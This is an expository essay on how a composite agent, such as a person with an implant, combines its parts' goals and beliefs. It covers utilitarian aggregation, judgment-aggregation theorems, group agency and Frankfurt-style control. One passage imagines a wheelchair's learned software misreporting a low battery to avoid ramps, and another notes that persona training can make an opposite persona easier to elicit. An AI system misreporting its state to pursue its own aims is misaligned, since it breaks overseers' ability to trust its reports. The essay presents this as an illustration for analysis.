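The weights don't measure shares of control, because their size depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying all the device's utilities by ten changes none of its choices, and if its weight is then divided by ten, the whole's choices stay the same too. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until someone decides how to compare the two members' utilities.

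Even on a fixed scale, a party's weight isn't its share of the outcome. In the running example, each step from 4 towards 10 lowers the person's satisfaction by one point and raises the device's by one. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum is highest at 4 when the person's weight is 0.51 and at 10 when it is 0.49. At exactly 0.5, every level from 4 to 10 gives the same sum.

One common remedy is to rescale each member's utility so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose that, on levels from 0 to 10, the person prefers 4, the device prefers 10, and each loses one point of satisfaction for every level away from its preference. The person's satisfaction varies by 6 points and the device's by 10, so after rescaling, a step is worth 1/6 to the person and 1/10 to the device, and equal weights lead to level 4. If a clinician then rules out every level below 4, both vary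 by 6 points, and equal weights produce a tie among the remaining levels. The person's preferred level no longer wins outright, even though neither member would have chosen any of the levels removed.

A weight of zero is more informative, because it stays zero in any units and means that the whole will never give up anything for that member's sake. When both weights are positive, their ratio is the rate at which the whole would trade one member's utility for the other's. The weights describe the whole's preferences, but not how it came to have them. For example, a clinician who cares equally about two components might choose on their behalf while neither has any power. If the person and the device had the same utilities, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 would describe the same choices.

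### When the components disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all members assign the same probabilities to events. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) consider this assumption too restrictive, because people who all want peace and prosperity still disagree about how to achieve them.

Suppose a new stimulation program would serve the person's goals and hinder the device's in state 1, and do the reverse in state 2. Keeping the old program has a value of 0 for both, and their values have somehow been put on a common scale. The device's probability for a state is only the weight its controller gives to outcomes in that state.

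| | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 | Probability of state 1 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | +1 | −2 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| Device | −2 | +1 | 0.1 | +0.7 |
| Average of the two | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both components want the new program, but an agent with their average beliefs and average utilities would refuse it. Its beliefs don't affect this choice, because the program lowers its utility by 0.5 in either state.

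The figure of −0.5 is the mean of four expectations. Combining the person's beliefs with the person's utilities gives +0.7, as does combining the device's beliefs with the device's utilities. Combining either component's beliefs with the other's utilities gives −1.7. Averaging gives these mixed pairs, which neither component holds, the same weight as the pairs they do hold.

Different weights can make the whole accept this plan, but not every plan that both parts favor. Suppose the whole adopts the person's beliefs and gives the person's utility a weight of 0.8. It expects +0.22 from the program and accepts. Now change the device's payoffs to −10 in state 1 and +2 in state 2. The device expects +0.8 and the person still expects +0.7, but the whole gets −1.2 in both states and refuses. If the device's utility has any weight, there is some plan that both parts favor and the whole refuses. The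 whole must also copy the person's beliefs. If it gave state 1 a probability of 0.8, it would refuse a plan that pays the person +1 in state 1 and −6 in state 2, although the person expects +0.3 and the device might gain in both states.

In 1989 Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved that if two agents differ in both beliefs and utilities, a whole that maximises expected utility and always prefers what both of them prefer must have the beliefs and utilities of one of the two. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a version for any number of members, which also leads to some form of dictatorship. A stricter Pareto condition rules out even dictatorship, because the whole would have to prefer what the device prefers whenever the person was indifferent, and a copy of the person wouldn't do that.

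These proofs assume a wide range of possible plans and at least one case in which the members agree for the same reasons. Under those assumptions, no compromise between the person and the device can be a single rational agent of the usual kind and also respect everything they agree on.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

One response is to weaken the Pareto condition. Mongin (1997) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect it to end their traditional way of life and would be glad to see that happen. Others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience.

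Mongin argues that an observer needs reasons to rank one option above another, and that a bare preference isn't a reason. The observer therefore has to look at why the members prefer what they do. When their reasons conflict, their shared preference for an option gives the observer no reason to support or oppose it. Such cases are common. If two people have different probabilities and rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many options on which they will agree spuriously, that is, for conflicting reasons.

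Gilboa and colleagues describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. At 85 per cent, each has an expected utility of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1. But one of them will die, so their average utility will be −2 whoever wins.

Gilboa and colleagues make aggregation possible again by applying the Pareto condition only to options on which the members agree about the probability of every outcome. They prove that this restricted condition holds exactly when the whole's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. For example, if both members give an event a probability of one half, both are indifferent between betting on it and betting against it. The whole must then be indifferent too, so it must also give the event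 a probability of one half.

The agent that expected −0.5 satisfies this condition. So would many others, because the weights for beliefs and utilities can differ. A composite agent could take all its utilities from the person and all its beliefs from the device, which might suit someone whose implant has excellent sensors. This agent would expect −1.7 from the new program and refuse it, so the person's goals would govern the decision even though the person wants the program.

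Both arguments apply better to an outside observer than to a composite agent. An international organisation can decline to pay for Mongin's bridge. But if a person and a device each have a veto and nothing can overrule them, neither will use it and the new program will run. The averaged agent's refusal would take effect only if some part of the composite could overrule both components.

Averaging beliefs also has its own problem, which Mongin shows with an urn in which one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball and put it back, without seeing each other's draw. Each then estimates the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew white will say 0.1, since the total is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say 0.1, every average of their estimates is 0.1. But anyone who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white, so the total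 is certainly even.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the related objection that the restricted condition can commit the whole to a preference that every member would abandon after pooling their private information. Averaging therefore suits members who disagree about the same evidence better than it suits members who have seen different evidence. A person and an implant usually have different evidence, since the implant records signals that the person can't feel.

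Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a compromise in which the whole must follow a unanimous preference only if some single belief would justify it for every member. The stimulation program fails this test because the person gains only if state 1 has a probability above 2/3, and the device only if it is below 1/3. If the payoffs were +3 and −1 for the person and −1 and +3 for the device, both would gain at a probability of one half. The whole should then accept, even though its members still disagree about the odds.

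### Giving more weight to the better predictor

The other response is to keep the Pareto condition and change what the whole is like. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks what kind of machine two parties would build to act for them both, if each knows what the other believes and neither will budge. A policy for the machine is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both of them, each judging by their own beliefs. He shows that such a policy must maximise:

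w₁ × (what the first party expects) + w₂ × (what the second party expects)

This leaves out the mixed pairs. With equal weights, the new stimulation program scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = +0.7, and the machine adopts it.

The weights don't stay fixed. After the machine observes something, each party's weight changes in proportion to the probability that party had given to the observation:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability given to what happened

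Suppose the person and the device start with equal weights of 0.5, and the person had given an observation a probability of 0.8 and the device 0.2. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.4 and 0.1, which rescale to new weights of 0.8 and 0.2. After a second observation to which they had given the same probabilities, the person's weight is about 0.94. This is the arithmetic of Bayes' rule, but here it determines how much each one's utility counts. If the two have the same beliefs, the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's sum.

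Critch illustrates this with Alice, Bob and a robot that will divide a cake. Each person values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 they would get from sharing. With fixed weights, the robot would either make the same division whatever it sees or choose between tied options, and in both cases at least one person would expect less than 27.

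In effect, Alice and Bob have placed a bet and the robot settles it. If the two colours were equally likely, each would get 15 on average and would have been better off sharing. Their agreement is also spurious unanimity, because no single belief would make the bet attractive to both. A composite that followed the no-betting condition would therefore be free to refuse it. Critch replies that he is describing the policy two parties would agree to. If they turned down the shifting weights, both would give up something they thought valuable. The dispute is about whether a composite should serve its members' aims as they see them beforehand or as they would look under a shared view of the facts.

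Critch's machine does not contradict the theorem about dictatorship, which assumes that an agent values an outcome equally in every state. The machine behaves like a single agent that is unsure which party has both the correct beliefs about the world and the right utility to pursue, so how much it values an outcome depends on which party is right.

The result doesn't determine the starting weights. A policy that ignores one party is also Pareto optimal, so the parties still have to bargain, and what each would get without a deal affects what they will accept. They may have reasons to misreport their beliefs. The weights depend on how well each party predicts everything the machine observes, including things unrelated to the parties' goals. This is a further worry for a person with an implant, because a device that was very good at predicting the noise in its own sensors would gain more influence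 over how much stimulation the person receives.

### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent's beliefs and goals with the same numbers. An agent is a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, and it favours the ones it gives a high probability. Its welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of that probability. They compare two ways to combine agents, with weights b₁ and b₂ that add up to 1:

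linear pool: P = b₁ × P₁ + b₂ × P₂

logarithmic pool: P = P₁^b₁ × P₂^b₂ / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The logarithmic pool comes from adding the members' weighted welfares, as in Harsanyi's sum, and turning the total back into probabilities. A member benefits from joining if its expected welfare is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own.

With only two outcomes, the two members can't both benefit, because the pooled probability of each outcome lies between their own. If both favour the same outcome, the member who favours it more strongly loses, because the pooled probability is lower than the one that member assigned. If they favour different outcomes, both lose.

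Under linear pooling, joint benefit is impossible however many outcomes there are. An average of two distributions is at least as uncertain as the two are on average, so the members' gains, weighted by b₁ and b₂, cannot add up to more than zero. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to picking a member at random and letting that member decide.

With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone. Here is a small case with equal weights, in which the person and the device share a favourite outcome, A, and differ about the other two:

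| | A | B | C | Each member's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.375 |
| Device alone | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.375 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.417 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 | −0.360 |

Each member gives a very low probability to the other's second choice. Multiplying the probabilities therefore lowers the total probability of B and C and raises A's.

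Some sets of agents can't all benefit from pooling, whatever their weights. Even when a member benefits, a part of that member may lose. Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some chance is the logarithmic pool of any number of different agents. This is discouraging for the explanation test, because behaviour that looks like a pool of two particular agents also looks like a pool of countless other combinations of agents.

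A member's weight in the pool doesn't measure its control. If one member's weight rises while the pooled distribution hardly changes, something else must have offset the increase, such as a higher weight for a member that shifts the distribution in the opposite direction. Lee and colleagues use this offsetting effect to model reports that training a language model to adopt a benevolent persona can make the opposite persona easier to bring out.

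All this assumes that welfare is the logarithm of an agent's own probabilities. The assumption has some justification for language models, because training adjusts them to maximise the log-probability of the text they learn from. It also removes the problem of arbitrary units. But what training maximises is not necessarily good for the model, and the assumption is plainly wrong for many other agents. For example, people who expect a hard winter are not better off if it comes than if a mild one does.

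The impossibility results hold only if the welfare functions are restricted. Suppose the supporters of two rival teams each expect their own side to lose, with a probability of 0.7. Pooling their forecasts by either method gives each team an even chance. Both groups now think their team is more likely to win than they did before, although only one team can win. Lee and colleagues prove that this kind of joint benefit is possible when the welfare functions are unrestricted. But the supporters have only become more hopeful, and neither team is more likely to win.

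The possibility result is fragile too. In the table, the person gains because pooling makes A more likely than the person alone would make it. But a person who could choose A outright would have a welfare of ln 0.9, or about −0.105, which no pool can exceed. Joint benefit therefore requires members who, acting alone, would not reliably do what they most prefer. That may describe people and language models well enough, but not a controller that always drives the level as high as it can.

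### Leaving some options unranked

The rules so far give the composite agent a complete ranking of its options, but giving each of the two parts a veto leaves some options unranked. In the running example, these are the levels between 4 and 10.

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argued that an agent can rationally refuse to trade two options in either direction. He described a two-member committee that must agree unanimously on pizza toppings. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. The committee will trade plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both together, but it will never trade pepperoni and mushrooms for each other. An indifferent committee would swap them freely. No ordinary utility function over toppings captures these preferences, yet nobody can make money by leading the committee through a cycle of trades.

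He also showed the converse, that any preferences over a finite number of options that contain no cycles match those of some committee whose members all have vetoes. But an agent with such preferences need not contain a committee, since a single agent that lacked some preferences would behave in the same way. A reader commented that the unanimity rule fully explained the result and the subagents added nothing, and Wentworth largely agreed.

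He later changed his mind about the main claim. Wentworth and a co-author (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that a committee like this is missing an opportunity. John and David share a pizza and receive a few random offers to exchange it for another. They accept only if both prefer the new one. These are their utilities:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
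| John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy. Suppose they agree to drop these vetoes. If each move then happens an extra 10 per cent of the time, they have anchovy as often as before, mushroom 10 per cent less often and pepperoni 10 per cent more often. Each gains 0.1 on average. If one move is offered more often than the other, they can draw lots to decide whether its veto lapses, with odds that keep the two moves in balance.

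The person and the device could make a similar deal. Both prefer a level of 3 to a level of 2, but they disagree about how 9 compares with either. The person could allow some moves from 2 to 9 if the device allowed the same number from 9 to 3. The pair would then spend less time at 2 and more at 3.

*Why Not Subagents?* concludes that members who can make binding agreements will keep making such deals until the whole has a complete ranking and acts like a single utility maximiser. The argument is informal and has some gaps. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they could foresee both offers, they could accept them as a pair without a contract. They also have to agree about which offers are likely. If they don't, there may be no odds that suit them both, though they could then bet on the offers, much as Alice and Bob bet on the colour of the cake.

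The contract also has to be enforceable. In the person's deal with the device, the level first moves from 2 to 9, which puts it five points from the person's ideal instead of two. The person gains only if the device later allows the move down to 3, but once the level is at 9, the device would do better to keep its veto.

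## When a group has attitudes its members lack

Utilities and probabilities come in degrees, so a rule for combining them can settle on an intermediate value. Other decisions depend on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a court should find a contract valid or whether a stimulator should raise its output. Combining members' answers to such questions can give the group an opinion that most of them, and occasionally all of them, reject.

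### Three judges and a contract

Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law she is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and she broke it. These are the judges' opinions:

| | Valid contract? | Did she break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | No | No |
| Second judge | No | Yes | No |
| Third judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

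Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the judges vote directly on liability (the conclusion-based procedure), the defendant is found not liable. If they vote on the two premises and apply the law to the results (the premise-based procedure), she is found liable. The verdict depends on the procedure, even though each judge's views stay the same.

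The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem in courts. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls the general version the discursive dilemma and finds it wherever a group gives reasons for its decisions. In one example, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so two of the three accept each condition, but none of them wants to give up the pay rise.

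The United States Supreme Court did something similar in 1949, when it decided whether Congress could open the federal courts to certain lawsuits involving residents of Washington, D.C. Three justices upheld the law on one ground, which the other six rejected, and two upheld it on another, which the other seven rejected. The law survived by five votes to four. In dissent, Felix Frankfurter complained that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result".

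A group can also run into the dilemma over time. A party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, with different majorities each time. In September it has to vote on cutting other spending, and its earlier decisions may commit it to an answer that most members oppose. Pettit points out that the party can also stay consistent by following the new majority and giving up one of its earlier promises.

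### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is not the only rule with this problem, as List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved. They considered any rule that takes each member's judgements and returns a set of judgements for the group. The group has at least two members, and its agenda includes two independent statements, p and q, the combined statement "p and q", and the negation of each of these. The rule must meet three conditions:

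- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of opinions, provided that each member's own opinions are rational.
- Anonymity: if the members exchange opinions with each other, the result stays the same.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a statement depends only on which members accept that statement, and it does so in the same way for every statement.

The group's judgements must also be complete (it accepts either each statement or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from the statements it has accepted). List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all these conditions.

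The three judges show why. Let p be "the contract was valid" and q be "she broke it". Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both p and q". Anonymity and systematicity require the court to treat statements with equal numbers of supporters alike, so it must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because "p and q" follows from the first two. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", because it has not accepted the negation. But "p and q" implies p, which the court has not accepted.

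A group can avoid this problem only by giving up one of the requirements. The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because it treats premises and conclusions differently. Appointing one member to decide everything gives up anonymity. Requiring more than a simple majority gives up completeness. With k questions, a threshold above (k − 1)/k of the votes keeps the group consistent. For the three questions about the contract, the threshold would have to be above two thirds, so all three judges would have to agree. They aren't unanimous on any of the questions, so the court would answer none of them.

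A group with an odd number of members avoids the problem if they can stand in a line so that, on each question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The majority's judgements are then the same as those of the member in the middle. List and Pettit mention deliberation as one way a group might get closer to this pattern, though it may not succeed.

### Why a pair needs a tie-breaker

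With two members, a single disagreement is enough to prove the theorem. Suppose the person accepts p and the device accepts not-p. Each statement then has one supporter. Anonymity makes it irrelevant which member that supporter is, and systematicity requires the pair to treat p and not-p the same way. The pair therefore accepts both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

List and Pettit mention ties only to stress that their theorem also holds for groups that can't have them. But ties are the main difficulty for a pair. If ten people each vote yes or no at random, about a quarter of their non-unanimous votes are ties. When two components disagree about a yes-or-no question, they always tie, so whatever breaks ties settles every disagreement.

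In a companion paper, List and Pettit recall a 1952 theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May, which shows that majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets a short list of attractive conditions. But the theorem allows a tie as a result, and an implant that has to do something can't act on a tie.

The obvious tie-breaker is one of the components. If the device's answer prevails whenever it and the person disagree, the composite's judgements are always the same as the device's, since in all other cases the two already agree.

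A clinician could break the ties instead, which amounts to majority voting among three. But the discursive dilemma returns if the person, the device and the clinician hold the opinions of the first, second and third judges. The composite then accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion.

A rule that counts every tie as "no" can still favour one side, because the result depends on how the question is worded. Suppose a clinician has limited the level to 4, which the person likes, while the device would go higher. A tie on whether to lift the limit leaves it in place, but a tie on whether to keep the limit removes it. Whoever words the questions therefore decides the disagreements, much as a setter does by choosing what to propose.

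Tossing a coin would avoid this, and over many disagreements each component would win about half the time. A separate toss for each question could still produce an inconsistent set of answers, but a single toss to choose one component's whole set of answers would not.

The components could also divide the questions between them. For example, a person and a wheelchair with its own sensors and software might together take a ramp if and only if the ramp is dry enough and the battery will last. The person judges whether the ramp is dry enough, and the wheelchair determines whether the battery will last.

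| | Is the ramp dry enough? | Will the battery last? | Take the ramp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Yes | No | No |
| Wheelchair | No | Yes | No |
| The pair | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Either component would have stayed off the ramp on its own, but together they go down it. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen discusses a case of this kind from Franz Dietrich and List. Two groups of experts each settle one premise, and the organisation adopts a conclusion that all the experts reject.

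The conflict test gives mixed results here. The pair would stay put if the person changed their mind about the ramp or if the wheelchair's estimate of the battery changed. But neither component can change the outcome by changing its opinion about whether to take the ramp. If a designer had given the ramp question to the wheelchair and the battery question to the person, both answers would have been no.

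### The case for group agents

Philosophers disagree about whether a group like this has attitudes of its own. Eliminativists say that talk of what a group believes or wants is at most shorthand for facts about its members. Realists say that some groups are agents in their own right, and that we miss something about their behaviour if we look only at the members. List and Pettit made the best-known case for realism in *Group Agency* (2011).

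Their argument starts from the theorem. A group that acts on its judgements has to keep them reasonably consistent and complete. Outside special cases, it can't do this reliably if its attitude to each statement depends only on its members' attitudes to that same statement. The group's attitude has to depend on the members' attitudes to a whole set of connected statements. List calls this holistic supervenience in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*. A group's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions if the group's attitudes can't differ unless those contributions do.

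For example, suppose the court uses the premise-based procedure, and the second judge decides that the defendant didn't break the contract after all. The judges' opinions on liability stay the same, with two against and one in favour. But only one judge now thinks she broke the contract, so the verdict changes from liable to not liable. Someone who knew only the judges' opinions on liability couldn't have predicted the change.

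List compares a group's relation to its members with a mind's relation to its brain. He holds that neurons determine what a person believes, but that no belief corresponds neatly to one type of neural event. Likewise, a group consists only of its organised members, but its attitudes don't match theirs one by one. Realists of this kind treat a group as an agent when the intentional stance works on it. A crowd that happens to be in Times Square is not an agent, because nothing organises its members into a system that forms beliefs and acts on them.

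### Three senses of "the hybrid's goals"

List distinguishes three kinds of collective attitude that people often confuse. A hybrid of a person and a machine could have a goal in any of the three senses.

An aggregate attitude is a summary of what the members think, such as the result of an opinion poll. One observer could average 4 and 10 and say that the person and the device in the running example want a level of 7. Another could give the device more weight and say 8. The pair has no definite aggregate goal until someone picks a rule for combining their goals. Even then, the summary need not affect what the pair does, and it need not be consistent, since a poll is not an agent.

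In List's sense, an attitude is common when every member holds it, believes that the others hold it, believes that the others believe that everyone holds it, and so on. The person and the device both prefer a level of 4 to a level of 0, but a simple controller has no beliefs about what the person wants, so this preference is shared but not common. Members can also be wrong about each other's attitudes. List cites research on students who disliked heavy drinking and assumed that other students were more comfortable with it. A patient who assumes that an implant aims at her recovery may be making a similar mistake.

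A corporate attitude belongs to a group as an agent and guides what the group does. Companies, courts and states have such attitudes, and a state can have them on subjects that most of its citizens have never thought about. A group's attitudes must be at least roughly rational, because otherwise there would be little reason to call the group an agent. List thinks the burden of proof is on whoever claims that a group is an agent, though not on whoever claims that a human being is one.

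When a person and a device disagree, only the corporate sense identifies what the composite itself is pursuing. Many hybrids will have no separate goal of this kind. Moen does not regard a group under a dictator as an agent in its own right, because its attitudes are simply the dictator's. A pair in which one component breaks every tie is such a group. The wheelchair and its user come closer to being an agent, since they can act on a conclusion that neither holds. But doing so once, on a trip down a ramp, is not enough. The pair would have to form judgements and act on them systematically.

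### Objections to group agents

Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, dispute the step from the theorem to realism. They read List and Pettit as assuming that individual members can explain a group's decisions only if systematicity holds. The premise-based court makes this doubtful, because the judges' votes on the premises, together with the procedure, fully explain the verdict. Alexander and Morley also examined how a powerful international regulatory board reaches its judgements, and they argue that each of List and Pettit's conditions can fail there for reasons that are easy to explain by looking at individuals.

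One board can't show that every group is like this. Alexander and Morley accept that irreducible group agents are possible, but they want realists to produce an actual example. Realists can answer that they never denied that members determine what a group does. List and Pettit describe the autonomy of groups as "epistemological rather than ontological", meaning that it concerns how we can understand groups, not what they consist of. Alexander and Morley reply that if this means only that tracking all the members is hard work, the claim is true but not very interesting.

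The practical claim is also weakest for small composites. Nobody could follow every official in a state, so it helps to ask what the state wants. But a person with one implant has only two components and a rule for combining them, and an observer who knows the components and the rule can explain what the pair does without positing a further agent.

Moen objects that members don't always vote honestly. Suppose the court uses the premise-based procedure, and the first judge cares mostly about freeing the defendant. She believes the contract was valid but votes that it wasn't. That premise now fails two to one, and the defendant goes free, as would have happened under the conclusion-based procedure. A single insincere vote has cancelled the effect of a procedure that was supposed to give the court a mind of its own.

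Strategic voting can also leave a group with false beliefs. Moen imagines a political party whose three members all believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them don't want the party to support emissions cuts. To be safe, they vote that greenhouse gases don't cause warming, and the party adopts a belief that every member knows to be false. Honest votes would also have blocked the policy, because the same two members formed a majority against the claim that warming calls for emissions cuts. But people who are unsure how others will vote may well want the extra protection. An observer who treated the party as a rational agent would expect it to believe the evidence, and could explain the mistake only by looking at its members.

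List and Pettit foresaw strategic voting. They suggest procedures under which members gain nothing by lying, or a culture in which members earn each other's respect by being honest. Moen answers that such procedures work only when members happen to care about the right questions, and that List and Pettit admit it is hard to see how to change what people care about. This objection weakens the case for realism more in groups with strong factions than in groups whose members mainly want to get the facts right.

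Moen grants that individual people also hold false beliefs for bad reasons, but denies that a person consists of smaller agents who mislead each other. A composite agent does consist of parts with goals, so the objection applies to it directly. For example, if the wheelchair's software had learned to avoid ramps, it might do so by reporting a low battery. An engineer can check that report with a meter, which is easier than checking whether a judge means what she says.

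Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts much of List and Pettit's reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. List and Pettit hold that if groups' intentions are always rational, a rule such as majority voting can't always determine them from the members' attitudes. They take the intentions to be rational and infer that some of them don't come from such a rule. Flanagan argues that any group intention we can identify does come from one, and concludes that group agency, unlike individual agency, is not rational.

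This conclusion fits a group that takes a separate majority vote on every question. It seems too strong for other groups, because the premise-based procedure also derives the group's attitudes from its members', and it keeps the court consistent. The theorem excludes only rules that treat all members and all statements alike.

### Hybrids, AI systems and agents made of agents

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä use arguments about group responsibility to ask whether robots, or hybrid agents made up of people and robots, could be responsible for what they do. If such a hybrid can be a group agent, blaming it need not mean blaming the person or the machine alone. But even if we knew that a hybrid was responsible for an action, we might not know whose goals the action served.

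List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares AI systems to companies. Both can be nonhuman agents that pursue goals, so he thinks they raise similar problems for the law. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can act as moral agents or someone else has agreed to accept liability. His comparison is between an AI system and a company as whole agents, whereas an implant is more like one member of the company's board.

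Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, asked for a more general theory in *Hierarchical Agency*, a 2024 blog post. Game theory describes how separate agents deal with one another, but he argues that we have no equally good account of how an agent relates to the agents it is made of. A useful theory would ascribe beliefs and goals to both the whole and its parts, and describe what happens when the two conflict, as when a company pursues something its employees oppose.

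One criticism of this proposal is that it describes a gap without filling it. Another is that the gap may be smaller than it looks, because economists already study how owners control managers and how voting rules turn members' opinions into decisions. But those theories usually start from the members' goals and a set of rules, and they don't give conditions for the result to count as an agent. Lee, Kondor and Ngo's pooling model describes the parts and the whole in the same terms, but only under its special assumption about welfare. List and Pettit's theorem limits any theory of this kind. A theory that derived the whole's judgements from the parts' judgements one statement at a time, treating all parts and statements alike, would fail even for two components that disagreed about a single question.

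## Control without the power to do otherwise

A committee chair may be able to replace any decision she dislikes but never do so, because the members have always decided as she would have. Who has governed, the members or the chair? Philosophers have argued about cases like this since 1969, mostly to determine when people are morally responsible for what they do. Responsibility isn't the same as governing, but most theories of responsibility require some kind of control, and the dispute has produced careful accounts of what that control might be.

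### An intervener who never intervenes

Most philosophers had assumed that people are responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) offered a counterexample. In it, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. He waits for Jones to make up his mind and will intervene only if Jones is about to decide on something else. Black can then use whatever means are needed, such as a threat, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. To explain how Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, Frankfurt supposes that Jones's face always twitches before he chooses one option and never before he chooses the other. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

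Jones could not have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt holds him just as responsible as he would be without Black, because Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. A fact that played no part in producing an action can't excuse it. Frankfurt therefore proposed a weaker principle, which excuses people if they acted only because they could not have done otherwise.

In another of his examples, three men each decide to do something, and each then receives a terrible threat demanding that he do it. The first ignores the threat. The second panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear. The third would have given in to the threat, but acts on the decision he had already made. All three do the same thing, but only the second has an excuse, because only he acted because of the threat.

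Frankfurt noted that a machine could take Black's place. This is less fanciful now than in 1969, because the software that turned on a red light when it predicted a foot movement already did part of what Black does.

Black needs some warning sign, and *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply that Jones therefore has an alternative after all, if only a thin one, because it is still open whether he gives the sign. The philosopher John Martin Fischer thinks this alternative is too thin to matter. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (2006), he asks us to imagine someone who isn't responsible because he has no alternatives. It is hard to see how adding the possibility of an involuntary blush that would trigger an intervention could make this person responsible. William Rowe and R. Jay Wallace complain that Fischer has simply declared which alternatives count,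 and he answers that philosophers sometimes have to rely on judgements they can't argue for further.

Some philosophers who share Frankfurt's conclusions reject his method. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. But it argues that Frankfurt's stories give people who already accept the common-sense principle no reason to abandon it. The principle is still in dispute, but to ask who governs a composite agent, we only need the distinction between producing an action and being able to rule out the alternatives.

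### The learner driver and her instructor

Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory on that distinction in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In one of their examples, a learner drives a car with dual controls. She steers it to the right, and her instructor, who also wants to go right, leaves his controls alone. If she had shown any sign of going another way, he would have taken over and steered right himself. The learner guides the car, though she could not have made it go anywhere else.

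In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) gives a version without an instructor. The steering works normally when the driver turns right, but a hidden fault would send the car right if he tried to turn any other way. He turns right and never discovers the fault.

Both drivers have guidance control, which agents exercise in how they actually produce an action, but they lack regulative control, which also requires the power to do otherwise. In Fischer's phrasing, the driver controls the car but does not have control *over* its movements. He thinks moral responsibility requires only guidance control.

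### Changing the reasons and keeping the mechanism

A driver who sneezes can also send a car to the right, so guiding a car must involve more than causing it to move. Fischer and Ravizza require the action to come from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the agent's own. They use "mechanism" to mean roughly the way the action came about, such as ordinary deliberation, as opposed to hypnosis or electrical stimulation of the brain.

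To test a mechanism, we keep it fixed, change the reasons and ask whether the action would change. Suppose the road to the right had been flooded. If the learner, deliberating as she actually did, would have noticed the water and tried to steer elsewhere, her mechanism passes this part of the test. The instructor would then have grabbed the wheel, but the test ignores that because it would have been a different mechanism. We imagine the flood only to learn about the way she actually drove, and she need not have been able to avoid it. In the same way, we can know that a bridge would hold a ten-tonne lorry even if the lorry can't get to it.

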